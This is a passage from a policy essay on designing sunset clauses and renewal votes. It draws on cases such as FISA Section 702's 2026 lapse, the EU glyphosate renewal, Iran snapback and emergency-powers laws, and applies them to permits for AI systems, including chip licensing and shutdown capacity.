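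The last practical date for a decision may come long before 2030. *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), a letter from the American Nuclear Society to state legislators, argues that they must decide during 2026 because the owner needs about two years to obtain nuclear fuel. It adds that short extensions make it harder to keep qualified staff. The society wants the plant to stay open until 2045, so it has a reason to stress the urgency. But if it is right about the fuel, a year or two of inaction could force California to interrupt the plant's operation or even close it.

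California's refusal would probably be more secure in court than Vermont's if legislators based it on cost. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new reactors because the state had economic reasons for it.

### A surveillance power that expired while surveillance continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court approved the agencies' general procedures for up to a year at a time, and they did not need a court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

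The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. It made 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Critics in both parties want Congress to require a warrant. The government stresses how much it relies on the power. According to an official figure cited in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), the power contributes to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

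Congress created Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025) and later renewed it several times. It came up for renewal again in April 2026. According to Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026), supporters of a warrant requirement held out in an overnight standoff, and Congress extended Section 702 by only ten days. Congress later moved the expiry date to 12 June.

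In early June, a three-year renewal of Section 702 seemed to have support from both parties in the Senate. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats considered Pulte unqualified, and even some firm supporters of Section 702 refused to renew it. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a long-term renewal, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, as Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports. Six days later the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day, partly because of the dispute over Pulte's appointment. It was the law's first lasting lapse.

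The surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) that a transition clause in the 2008 act keeps existing orders to companies in force until the orders themselves expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after Section 702 expired.

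Some members of Congress were not confident of this. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned before the lapse that no court had tested the idea. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that companies would lose their legal protection for handing over data. The Congressional Research Service gives good reasons to think the clause will hold. The clause expressly preserves the companies' protection, and the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying. In 2008 the same court ruled that similar wording kept orders in force after an earlier surveillance law expired.

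Once the court's approval runs out, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could hardly do that for 350,000 people. Collection might continue anyway. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

Since June the fight has largely been about which Congress should decide. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Himes wants a renewal before then because he expects the new Congress to insist on "a very different 702". Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some supporters plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026),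 the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 allies urged congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of that bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the power, has never felt so close to real reform. By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

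The transition clause spared the government a sudden loss of intelligence, and it gave voters an election before collection had to stop. It probably also made legislators more willing to risk a lapse. Its weakness is that the length of the extra period depends on when the court last gave its approval. If the agencies obtain a new approval the day before the power expires, they can keep collecting for almost a year. A clause that ended all collection six months after the expiry date would also have prevented a sudden stop, and legislators would have known from the start when collection had to end.

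### How the EU renewed glyphosate without a majority

The European Union resolves some deadlocks by letting another body decide. It approves the active ingredients of pesticides for fixed terms. Its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022, but the scientific reviews were running late. EU law requires the European Commission, the Union's executive, to extend an approval if a delay is not the applicant's fault, so the Commission added a year.

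In 2023 the Commission proposed a ten-year renewal and put it to a committee of national governments. The committee needed a qualified majority to accept or reject the proposal, which meant at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. It did not reach a majority either way in October, and neither did an appeal committee in November. EU rules then allowed the Commission to adopt its own proposal, and it renewed the approval until December 2033.

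France and Germany, which together have about a third of the Union's population, abstained in both votes. Abstaining is attractive under this default because a government can tell farmers that it didn't vote for a ban and tell environmental groups that it didn't vote for renewal. The Commission had cut its proposal to five years in 2017 to win a qualified majority, but in 2023 it was able to renew the approval for ten years without one.

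The renewal may still have been right. In July 2023, the EU's food safety authority reported no critical areas of concern, although it listed gaps in the data. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but it was assessing whether the chemical could cause cancer at all, not how likely that was at the doses people encounter. The default was flawed because it let the Commission both write the proposal and break the deadlock over it. The Commission had little reason to compromise when it knew a divided committee would leave it free to act. A default that allowed only a one-year renewal would have kept farmers supplied while giving the governments and the Commission a reason to keep negotiating.

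### A vote to keep sanctions lifted

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council was to lift its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke those limits, but this would normally require a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

The negotiators got around the problem with a mechanism that diplomats called "snapback", which reversed the question the Council voted on. Under Resolution 2231, any state that was party to the deal could complain to the Council that Iran was seriously violating it. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it failed to do so, the old sanctions returned. Vetoing the resolution would therefore bring the sanctions back, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this,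 while Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions with a single veto.

Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025, before it was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to postpone the expiry if Iran resumed negotiations, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A resolution needs nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

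Snapback worked as designed, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as unlawful. The Council cannot force Russia or China to enforce sanctions they do not recognise, so the restored sanctions had less effect than the resolution called for. In 2020, the United States had tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal, but nearly all the other Council members replied that it was no longer a party and had no right to do so.

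A legislature could adapt this design to a technology that has been permitted for a long period. A safety regulator could file a formal warning about a system at any time, and the permission would end 90 days later unless the legislature voted to keep it. This would let legislators respond to a danger between expiry dates without assembling a majority against the technology. But a mistaken or hostile regulator could shut down a valuable service if the legislature were deadlocked. The law would therefore have to specify who may file a warning and what evidence they must publish.

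### A checklist for drafting the default

A good default should not stop a needed service by accident or let a permission continue through neglect. A drafter can check for both problems before the law passes:

1. Make sure that the body with the power to refuse can enforce its refusal. Find out whether a higher law or a treaty could override it, and which reasons for refusing would survive a challenge.
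2. Specify what happens if the decision-makers reject renewal, if they never vote, and if an application is still under review. A company that has lost a vote should not get the same extra time as one that is waiting for a late regulator.
3. Work out when the last practical decision has to be made, allowing time to order supplies, retrain staff or find a replacement. Put that date in the law as well as the expiry date.
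4. Let a permission continue during a review only if the holder applied early and supplied the necessary evidence. If the holder caused the delay, the extra time should shrink.
5. Put a fixed end date on any extra time, and do not let the holder or the regulator move it.
6. During the extra time, protect people who already rely on the technology but allow no new customers and no more powerful versions.
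7. If a deadlock passes the decision to another body, choose one that did not propose the renewal, and let it grant only a short one.
8. Keep inspections, safety duties and legal liability in force until the technology has actually stopped.
9. Allow an emergency stop at any time, so that nobody has to wait for an expiry date to deal with an obvious danger.

Suppose a legislature permits an AI system that helps run intensive-care wards until 30 June 2032. The developer must apply for renewal by June 2030, and the regulator must decide by December 2031. If the regulator refuses, hospitals have six months to return to other methods. If the regulator has not decided when the permission expires, hospitals that already use the system may keep it for up to one more year. During that time, no other hospital may start using it, and the developer may not install a more powerful version. If there is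 still no decision on 30 June 2033, the permission ends.

Under these rules, hospitals don't lose the system overnight if a deadline is missed, but they also can't keep using it for five years because a review is slow. The developer also has a reason to want a prompt decision, because it can't take on new customers while it waits. But the final date works only if the hospitals can still manage without the system in 2033. If they can't, legislators will probably pass an emergency extension.

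## Choosing who votes on renewal and by what majority

A law with an expiry date has to specify who can renew it and how many of them must agree. Governments have tried many combinations of voters and majorities in emergency-powers laws, which let them take normally illegal actions, such as detaining people without charge, until a danger has passed. Emergency powers resemble technology permits in that whoever holds one usually wants to keep it.

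### The possible deciders

The executive can act fastest and usually knows most about the danger, but it would be judging its own powers. The Roman Republic had a rule against this. In a crisis a consul could appoint a dictator but could not choose himself, and the dictator's term ended after six months and could not be renewed. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) counts about ninety dictators over three centuries, none of whom broke the time limit.

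A legislature is slower, but its members have to defend their votes in public. They may also vote for reasons unrelated to the power up for renewal, as when Section 702 lapsed partly because of a dispute over an appointment.

Courts can check whether the legal conditions for an emergency exist, but they may not want to. Lauenroth (2025) points out in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that American judges usually avoid ruling on national security. They treat the question as political, or find that the people suing cannot show that the power harmed them. Judges are also poorly placed to decide whether a society still wants a lawful technology.

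The public can decide by referendum, as Austrians did over Zwentendorf. Swiss voters voted three times between 2021 and 2023 on whether to keep the Covid-19 Act, and each time 60 to 62 percent said yes. A referendum gives a decision great authority but takes a long time to arrange. The third Swiss vote was on an extension already in force, and took place more than a year after the government had lifted its last restrictions.

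### A president who renews his own powers

In the United States, the president renews national emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* describes three safeguards in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which was meant to restrain presidents. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end an emergency at any time without the president's signature. Congress would also meet every six months during an emergency to consider a vote on ending it.

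The yearly expiry of national emergencies has turned out to be a formality, because the president can renew one just by publishing a notice and telling Congress. Congress is also supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months, but it ignored this duty for decades, and neither chamber voted on ending one until 2019.

The Supreme Court removed the remaining safeguard in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, a case in which the House of Representatives had overruled the immigration authorities' decision to let a foreign student stay. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, so a president can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override. Weitzman (2021) argues that this change undermined the whole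 Act, and that the original procedure was constitutional on a more practical reading of *Chadha*.

In 2019, President Trump declared a border emergency to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Under the original 1976 procedure, the first two votes would have ended the emergency.

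Party leaders can also prevent a vote. The Act sets deadlines in calendar days for bringing a resolution to the floor. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergency Trump had declared to justify tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

Roughly 50 US national emergencies are in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Most of the 50 support economic sanctions, which many members of Congress would probably vote to keep, so their age is not proof of abuse. But none of them has needed a majority vote in Congress to continue. Congress has ended only one emergency, over Covid-19, in April 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution just a month before he planned to end the emergency himself.

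Reformers want to require Congress's approval for an emergency to continue. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* describes proposals to end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it. Their sponsors range from Bernie Sanders on the left to Mike Lee on the right. The Cato Institute would also require Congress to approve each yearly renewal. Either change would have ended the border emergency, because its supporters were a minority in both chambers.

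### Legislatures that keep saying yes

Requiring a legislative vote does not guarantee that an emergency will end. Israel's parliament can extend a state of emergency by simple majority for up to a year at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how these extensions have kept a state of emergency in force since the country's founding in 1948, partly to preserve other rules that depend on it.

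After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French president declared a state of emergency for 12 days, the longest the law allowed without parliament's approval. According to Temple University, renewals kept it in force until 2017. The first extension passed the National Assembly by 551 votes to 6. By the time the emergency ended, a new statute had made several of its powers part of ordinary law.

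In a parliamentary system, the government normally controls a majority of the legislature, so requiring a simple majority for renewal may add little to the government's own decision. A minister who wants to keep a power asks members of their own party, who have strong reasons to agree.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposes making each renewal harder than the last. The executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months, and each further two-month extension would need a larger majority. The table shows the votes required in a 100-member legislature if every member votes.

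| Stage | Duration | Votes needed | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acting alone | One week, or two if the legislature is not in session | None | None |
| First approval | Two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| First extension | Two months | 60 | 41 |
| Second extension | Two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every later extension | Two months | 80 | 21 |

After about seven months, an emergency could continue only if four-fifths of the legislature supported it. Ackerman thinks modern societies are too divided to sustain that for long, unless devastating terrorist attacks continue. A president who would soon need the opposition's votes would have a reason to use the powers cautiously from the start. The governing party would also find it harder to campaign as the nation's sole protector.

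The rule also gives nervous legislators a way to change their minds. Just after an attack, a legislator who cares about civil liberties can vote for the emergency, knowing it would pass anyway. Four months later, the same legislator can say the danger has eased, vote no, and point to the earlier vote if accused of being soft on terrorism.

A government might avoid the higher thresholds by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day. To prevent this, Ackerman would lower the threshold as gradually as it rose. If the last extension needed 80 percent, a new emergency would need 70 percent after two months, then 60 percent, and only later a simple majority.

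Requiring a larger majority for each extension gives the executive a stronger reason to hide its mistakes, since it could lose the votes it needs if embarrassing facts came out. Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all government documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would pick the one it disliked least. The committees would report to the legislature before every extension, in secret if necessary.

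Ackerman prefers a rising majority to a fixed limit such as Poland's. A Polish state of emergency can last 90 days, with a single extension of 60 days, after which it must end even if the danger continues. Ackerman fears that a government still facing a real danger on day 151 would break the law. A rising majority leaves a legal way to continue if nearly everyone agrees it is necessary.

### South Africa's milder version

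South Africa's 1996 constitution, written after years of emergency rule under apartheid, was the first to use a rising majority. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months. The first needs the votes of a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs at least 60 percent.

Whether a 60 percent requirement is an obstacle depends on the last election. Ackerman notes that the African National Congress (ANC) won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, more than the 240 it would have needed to extend an emergency alone. In 2024 it won 159. Adding the 87 seats of the Democratic Alliance, its largest rival, would have given it 246, only six more than it needed.

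When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the South African government bypassed section 37 by declaring a "state of disaster" under a 2002 statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. It lasted just over two years and included some of the strictest lockdowns in the world. The statute did not permit everything that a constitutional emergency would have, but it was evidently enough. A demanding renewal vote is of little use if the government can get similar powers under another law. A drafter who requires a 60 percent vote to renew an AI permit should check whether a minister could approve the same system under a different law.

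### Does a rising majority give a minority too much control?

The obvious objection is that 21 legislators out of 100 could overrule the other 79. Lauenroth quotes Madison and Hamilton, who both opposed requiring more than a simple majority for ordinary decisions. Madison wrote that "the power would be transferred to the minority."

Ackerman replies that emergency powers differ from ordinary decisions, so it is reasonable to require broader agreement as time passes. The government may be holding hundreds or thousands of people without the evidence the law normally demands, and six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does. A minority that blocks renewal can only restore normal law, under which the government still has the police and the courts.

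This reply is good when returning to normal is safe, but much less persuasive for a technology that people already depend on. If hospitals need an AI system to run their intensive-care wards, 21 legislators who can switch it off can demand almost anything in return for their votes. Under a simple majority, a small group has this power only when the rest of the legislature is closely divided.

*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) warns that having an official emergency procedure may lead governments to use it too often. If terrorists killed a dozen people at a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that the attack was too small to count as an emergency. If such attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency rule, the country would spend a tenth of its time under exceptional powers. The paper also argues that much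 useful counterterrorism is patient, continuous work, such as translating and sharing intelligence, which does not fit a short grant of sweeping power.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's own account of the problem rules out his remedy. Legislators who panic after an attack and give the executive whatever it wants may also exempt it from the rising majorities. In the United States, Ackerman's scheme would probably be an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could amend by simple majority with the president's support. South Africa's rule is safer in this respect because it is in the constitution.

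### Decades of renewals in Britain

Britain has held renewal votes on terrorism powers for longer than almost any other democracy. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers bar people from Great Britain. The powers were due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed or re-enacted them, with changes, until a permanent terrorism law replaced them in 2001.

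The Labour opposition voted against renewal for about a decade from the early 1980s and lost every time because the Conservative government had a majority. Members could not amend a renewal order, so anyone who objected to one power had to vote against all of them. Few politicians wanted to do that while the Irish Republican Army was planting bombs.

The Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. The Commons agreed by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count in October 2021. Most of the temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022.

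These votes mattered less than they seemed to. Ministers had imposed the English lockdowns mainly under a public health act from 1984, so refusing to renew the Coronavirus Act would not have ended them. But the votes did have some effect. Shortly before the first one, dozens of Conservative members threatened to rebel, and the government promised that, where possible, the Commons would vote on major national restrictions before they took effect. Before the second vote, the government dropped 12 of the Act's provisions.

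### When legislatures refused

Canada provides one of the clearest cases of a legislature refusing to renew security powers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its parliament created a power to arrest people to prevent terrorism and another to compel witnesses to answer questions before a judge. The powers would expire after five years unless both houses extended them. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against an extension, so the powers lapsed.

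In 2007 the Conservative government wanted to keep preventive arrest and investigative hearings, but it did not have a majority in the Commons, which refused to renew them. The powers were also easy to give up because they had hardly been used. The police had never made a preventive arrest, and prosecutors had obtained only one order for an investigative hearing, which never took place. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and brought both powers back in 2013, with another five-year limit. The final vote came nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing. The 2007 refusal was still a real achievement for a sunset clause, since it kept the powers out of law for six years.

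The U.S. Congress passed the independent counsel law in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to let prosecutors outside the president's control investigate senior officials. The law needed renewal every five years. It lapsed in 1992, when Republicans were angry about the long investigation into the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and Congress revived it in 1994. By 1999 Democrats were just as angry about Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton, and Starr himself told the Senate that the law should expire. Congress let it lapse that June and has never brought it back.

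Letting the law expire was easier because both parties had by then suffered under it. The Justice Department also had replacement regulations ready that let the attorney general appoint a special counsel, so legislators were not giving up outside investigations entirely.

### Changes won by threatening to refuse

Opponents often use a renewal vote to change a law instead of ending it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which was due to expire in June 2015. Congress let the section lapse for a day and then restored it with a ban on bulk collection. It expired again in 2020, and Congress could not agree on terms for renewing it.

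The 2015 result was a considerable success for the sunset clause, but counting only refusals to renew would miss it because the power survived. Not every amendment is a success, however, because legislators also amend permanent laws, and some amendments at renewal expand a power. A fair test is whether opponents won a restriction that they could not have won without the deadline.

Texas has set renewal deadlines for its state agencies since 1977. A commission of legislators and members of the public reviews each agency, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. By 2023 the legislature had abolished 42 agencies outright and closed another 53 but moved some or all of their work elsewhere. Some of those abolished outright were small or had little left to do. Most agencies survive review, often with changes to their powers or management.

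The deadline also gives Texas politicians leverage in other disputes. In 2017 nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, helped to hold up a bill that the state medical board and several other agencies needed to stay open. He wanted a special session on a bill restricting which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session and legislators kept the agencies open, but the bathroom bill failed.

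*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites a 1990 survey in which the political scientist Richard Kearney found that twelve states had stopped their sunset reviews. The reasons included the work involved, heavy lobbying and little public participation. Texas may have kept going partly because its commission has a permanent professional staff, whereas a legislature that must borrow staff from other work has more reason to skip the review.

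### Does a promised vote make the first grant too easy?

If an expiry date makes a law easier to pass, as Gersen suspects, legislators may grant powers they would otherwise have rejected or narrowed. The danger is greatest if renewal is nearly automatic, because the legislature has then effectively granted a permanent power after examining it only as a temporary one. The legal scholar Emily Berman made this argument about American counterterrorism laws in 2013.

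There is some evidence that expiry dates help bills pass. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Underhill and Ayres report that 13 percent of the bills with an expiry date became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. Some of that gap could come from differences between the bills, since Congress has to pass certain temporary measures regularly. Using a model that assumes temporary laws take less effort to enact, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding an expiry date to a permanent bill raised its chance of passing by about 60 percent.

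Underhill and Ayres tested whether a sunset clause itself changes people's minds. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one proposed law, intended either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law's political slant was randomly assigned. The liberal overdose law would have legalised places where people could take drugs under medical supervision, the conservative one would have increased the penalties for possession, and the neutral one would have offered training to people who respond to overdoses.

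The researchers also varied the law's duration. Some participants read about a law with no expiry date. Others read that it would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, or unless the health department certified that it had worked. Everyone then rated their support on a seven-point scale.

Across the whole sample, neither kind of sunset clause significantly changed support. Both kinds made liberals more favourable to conservative laws but did not make conservatives more favourable to liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side compromises without getting anything back. If legislators behaved the same way, widespread use of sunset clauses could gradually make the law more conservative.

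The political difference is the less reliable part of the result. Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to respond equally, and they designed the sample, which included 857 liberals and 556 conservatives, to detect effects among all participants rather than within each group. They also ran many statistical tests without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by accident. Both policy goals were fairly liberal, so conservatives might have responded differently to a law about border security. Members of Congress, who know how renewals usually go, may also be harder to reassure than the public.

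Another finding is more relevant to the worry about easy grants. Participants thought Congress was less likely to keep an ineffective law if it had a sunset clause. They also thought a law with an ordinary five-year limit was more likely to work, even though its contents were otherwise the same. This confidence may often be misplaced, since legislatures in Britain and Israel renewed emergency powers for decades. A bill's sponsors could at least tell voters how often the legislature has refused to renew similar laws.

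### Lauenroth's defence of sunset clauses

Lauenroth thinks people who worry about easy grants mistake a correlation for a cause. He argues that legislators overreact to disasters and sometimes add an expiry date because they suspect they are overreacting. His main evidence is two laws from the same period without expiry dates. In 2001 Congress authorised military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and in 2002 it authorised the invasion of Iraq. Both laws gave presidents far more freedom than Congress had intended.

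Presidents have cited the 2001 law nearly forty times, for operations in countries including Niger, Somalia and Yemen. In 2014 President Obama relied on it to fight the Islamic State, although many legal scholars thought it did not apply. Congress avoided voting on that campaign, so its members could benefit from a popular war without sharing the blame if it went badly. A sunset clause would eventually have forced them to vote or let the whole authority expire.

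A sunset clause in the 2002 law could have changed the outcome of votes in Congress. The Trump administration cited the law in 2020 to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq. Congress responded with a resolution against unauthorised hostilities with Iran, which passed the House by 227 to 186 and the Senate by 55 to 45, but Trump vetoed it. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 law, but the Senate never took up the bill. Lauenroth notes that the same House vote would have ended the law if it had been expiring that year. Congress did not repeal it until December 2025.

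A sunset clause also helps Congress amend a power. If Congress passes a renewal that forbids military action against Iran, the president can accept the limit or veto the bill and lose the whole power. Even a president who dislikes the limit will probably sign.

Section 702 is Lauenroth's example of this working in practice. Congress added privacy protections when it renewed the power in 2018 and 2024, both times with less than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Lauenroth infers that the protections might have failed as a separate bill. This is plausible, but the votes are weak evidence for it. Some members opposed the renewals because they wanted stronger protections, and might well have supported a separate privacy bill. Lauenroth has better evidence that renewal deadlines encourage openness. As the 2023 deadline approached, the government declassified an unprecedented number of documents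 about the programme to persuade Congress to keep it.

Lauenroth only partly answers the worry about easy grants. Two bad permanent laws show that Congress can overreach without a sunset clause, but not whether a sunset clause makes overreach more likely. Fagan and Bilgel's figures suggest that it may. Even if some bad laws pass more easily, a legislature may still be better off if it can correct them later. The benefit depends on how often it does.

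He also accepts that Congress might fail to renew a power that the country needs, but answers that any law ought to have a majority behind it. Yet a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes to break, so 41 senators can stop a renewal that most of Congress wants. This already gives a minority about as much power over most renewals as Ackerman's 60 percent stage would. Lauenroth acknowledges this problem but thinks the benefits outweigh it.

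### A voting rule for a technology permit

Legislators could require a larger majority to expand a technology's permit than to renew it. This would limit the technology's growth without letting a minority shut it down. Suppose a legislature of 100 members needs 51 votes to renew the intensive-care system's permit for two years in the hospitals that already use it, and 60 votes to add hospitals or allow a more powerful version. If 55 members supported the system, those hospitals could keep using it, but its supporters would need five more votes to expand the permit.

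The other parts of Ackerman's plan would fit too. An opposition member could chair the committee that examines the system's record, and the committee could demand the developer's accident reports before each vote. Legislators should also be able to vote separately on each major use of the system, so that they can stop one use without rejecting the whole system.

A 60-vote rule would not restrain a party with 65 seats. It could also let 41 members block a sensible expansion of a technology that gets safer as it spreads. If the rule is in an ordinary statute, 51 members may be able to repeal it, but they would have to do so openly and explain why a system that could not win 60 votes should spread anyway.

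## Keeping the practical ability to switch the technology off

If the intensive-care system gets only 45 votes and loses its permit, nothing changes on the wards unless somebody can shut it down and the hospitals can treat patients without it. Both depend on shutdown capacity, meaning the technical, financial and human means to stop using a technology without unacceptable expense or harm. A legislature has to build that capacity while the permit is in force, because hospitals can't retrain their nurses in the week after a vote.

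### Chips that stop when a licence expires

A regulator can usually stop an AI system that runs on its developer's own servers by ordering the developer to turn it off. If the developer refuses, or operates in a country whose government won't help, the regulator needs some control over the hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe an idea called offline licensing, in which advanced AI chips would not work without a valid licence. The process would go roughly like this:

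1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores in it the public half of a pair of cryptographic keys. The licensing authority keeps the other half secret. Only the secret half can sign a licence, but every chip can use the public half to check the signature.
2. The chip's owner applies for a licence covering a set period or a set amount of computation.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a short digital file that names the chip and the limit, and sends it to the owner.
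4. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file is new and meant for that chip, and starts work.
5. A clock or meter inside the chip tracks how much of the licence is left.
6. When nothing is left, the chip stops or slows down until the owner installs a new licence.

The result is close to a sunset clause in hardware. The authority doesn't have to find or seize any chips, because they stop working unless it renews their licences. How fast a refusal takes effect depends on the type of licence. Suppose a data centre has 9,000 chips on 90-day licences, with renewal dates spread evenly. If the authority stops renewing, about 3,000 chips will stop working in the first 30 days and the rest by day 90. If each licence instead covers a set amount of computation, it would last twice as long on a chip running at half capacity, so nobody could be sure when the chip would stop.

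Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more general version. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could monitor everything going in and out and enforce a set of rules. One rule might require a current licence only for computations above a certain size. The second processor would also need new software every three months or so, and would block the chip if the update didn't arrive. Whoever controlled the rules could shorten that interval in a crisis.

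In 2025 the complete system existed only as a proposal. Some parts were already on sale, including Nvidia chips that could keep data encrypted during processing, though not yet for work spread across several chips. O'Gara and colleagues list unsolved engineering problems, such as protecting a chip from a government that has physical possession of it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. Chips already in data centres would lack the mechanism, so even a successful design would take years to cover most of the world's AI computing.

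Whoever holds the signing keys can switch off other people's computers. A government that held them alone could cut off a company whose owner had criticised it, or threaten another country's hospitals during a trade dispute, so foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that control over the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If any three of five governments could sign a licence, no single government could block it, but if all five had to sign, any one of them could stop every chip by refusing.

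Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, which would let certain uses continue whatever the key-holders decided later. They also propose making it impossible to remotely trigger the enclosure's response to tampering, since that response could destroy the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a careless design could help governments spy on citizens or expose trade secrets. Safeguards against abuse are worth having, but a legislature can't end a use that nobody can block.

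### Why nobody can recall published weights

Chip licences are much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download the file of weights, run the model on their own machines and pass copies to others without the developer knowing. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. A government can order websites to remove the file and forbid companies to sell access to the model, which would end much everyday use. But it can't recall the copies on private drives. Chip licences might still limit models that need a data centre, but Petrie and colleagues accept that their mechanism could govern only the most advanced AI.

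A permission to publish a model's weights can't really expire, because publication is permanent. The law can set an end date for selling a service based on the model, but a regulator should examine the model before publication as closely as it would for a permanent permission. Publication also has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model, and because the government can't take the model back, a hospital with its own copy keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or a minister changes their mind.

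### Collecting the money in advance

A company that has just lost its permit may not be able to pay for an orderly shutdown. The NRC therefore requires reactor owners to arrange funding for decommissioning while the plant is still earning money. Decommissioning means removing the radioactive parts and cleaning the site until it is safe for other uses. The NRC sets a minimum amount based on the reactor's type and size, and adjusts it for the prices of labour, energy and waste disposal. Most owners pay into a trust fund that they can't spend on anything else, and they must report on it at least every two years.

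A decommissioning fund can meet the NRC's minimum and still fall well short of the full cost. When Vermont Yankee closed, its fund held about $665 million. Its owner, Entergy, estimated the total cost at about $1.24 billion, including spent fuel storage and site restoration, which the NRC's minimum doesn't cover. Entergy planned to leave the reactor standing for decades while the fund grew, which NRC rules allow if the work is finished within 60 years. In 2019 it sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition company that promised to do most of the work by 2030.

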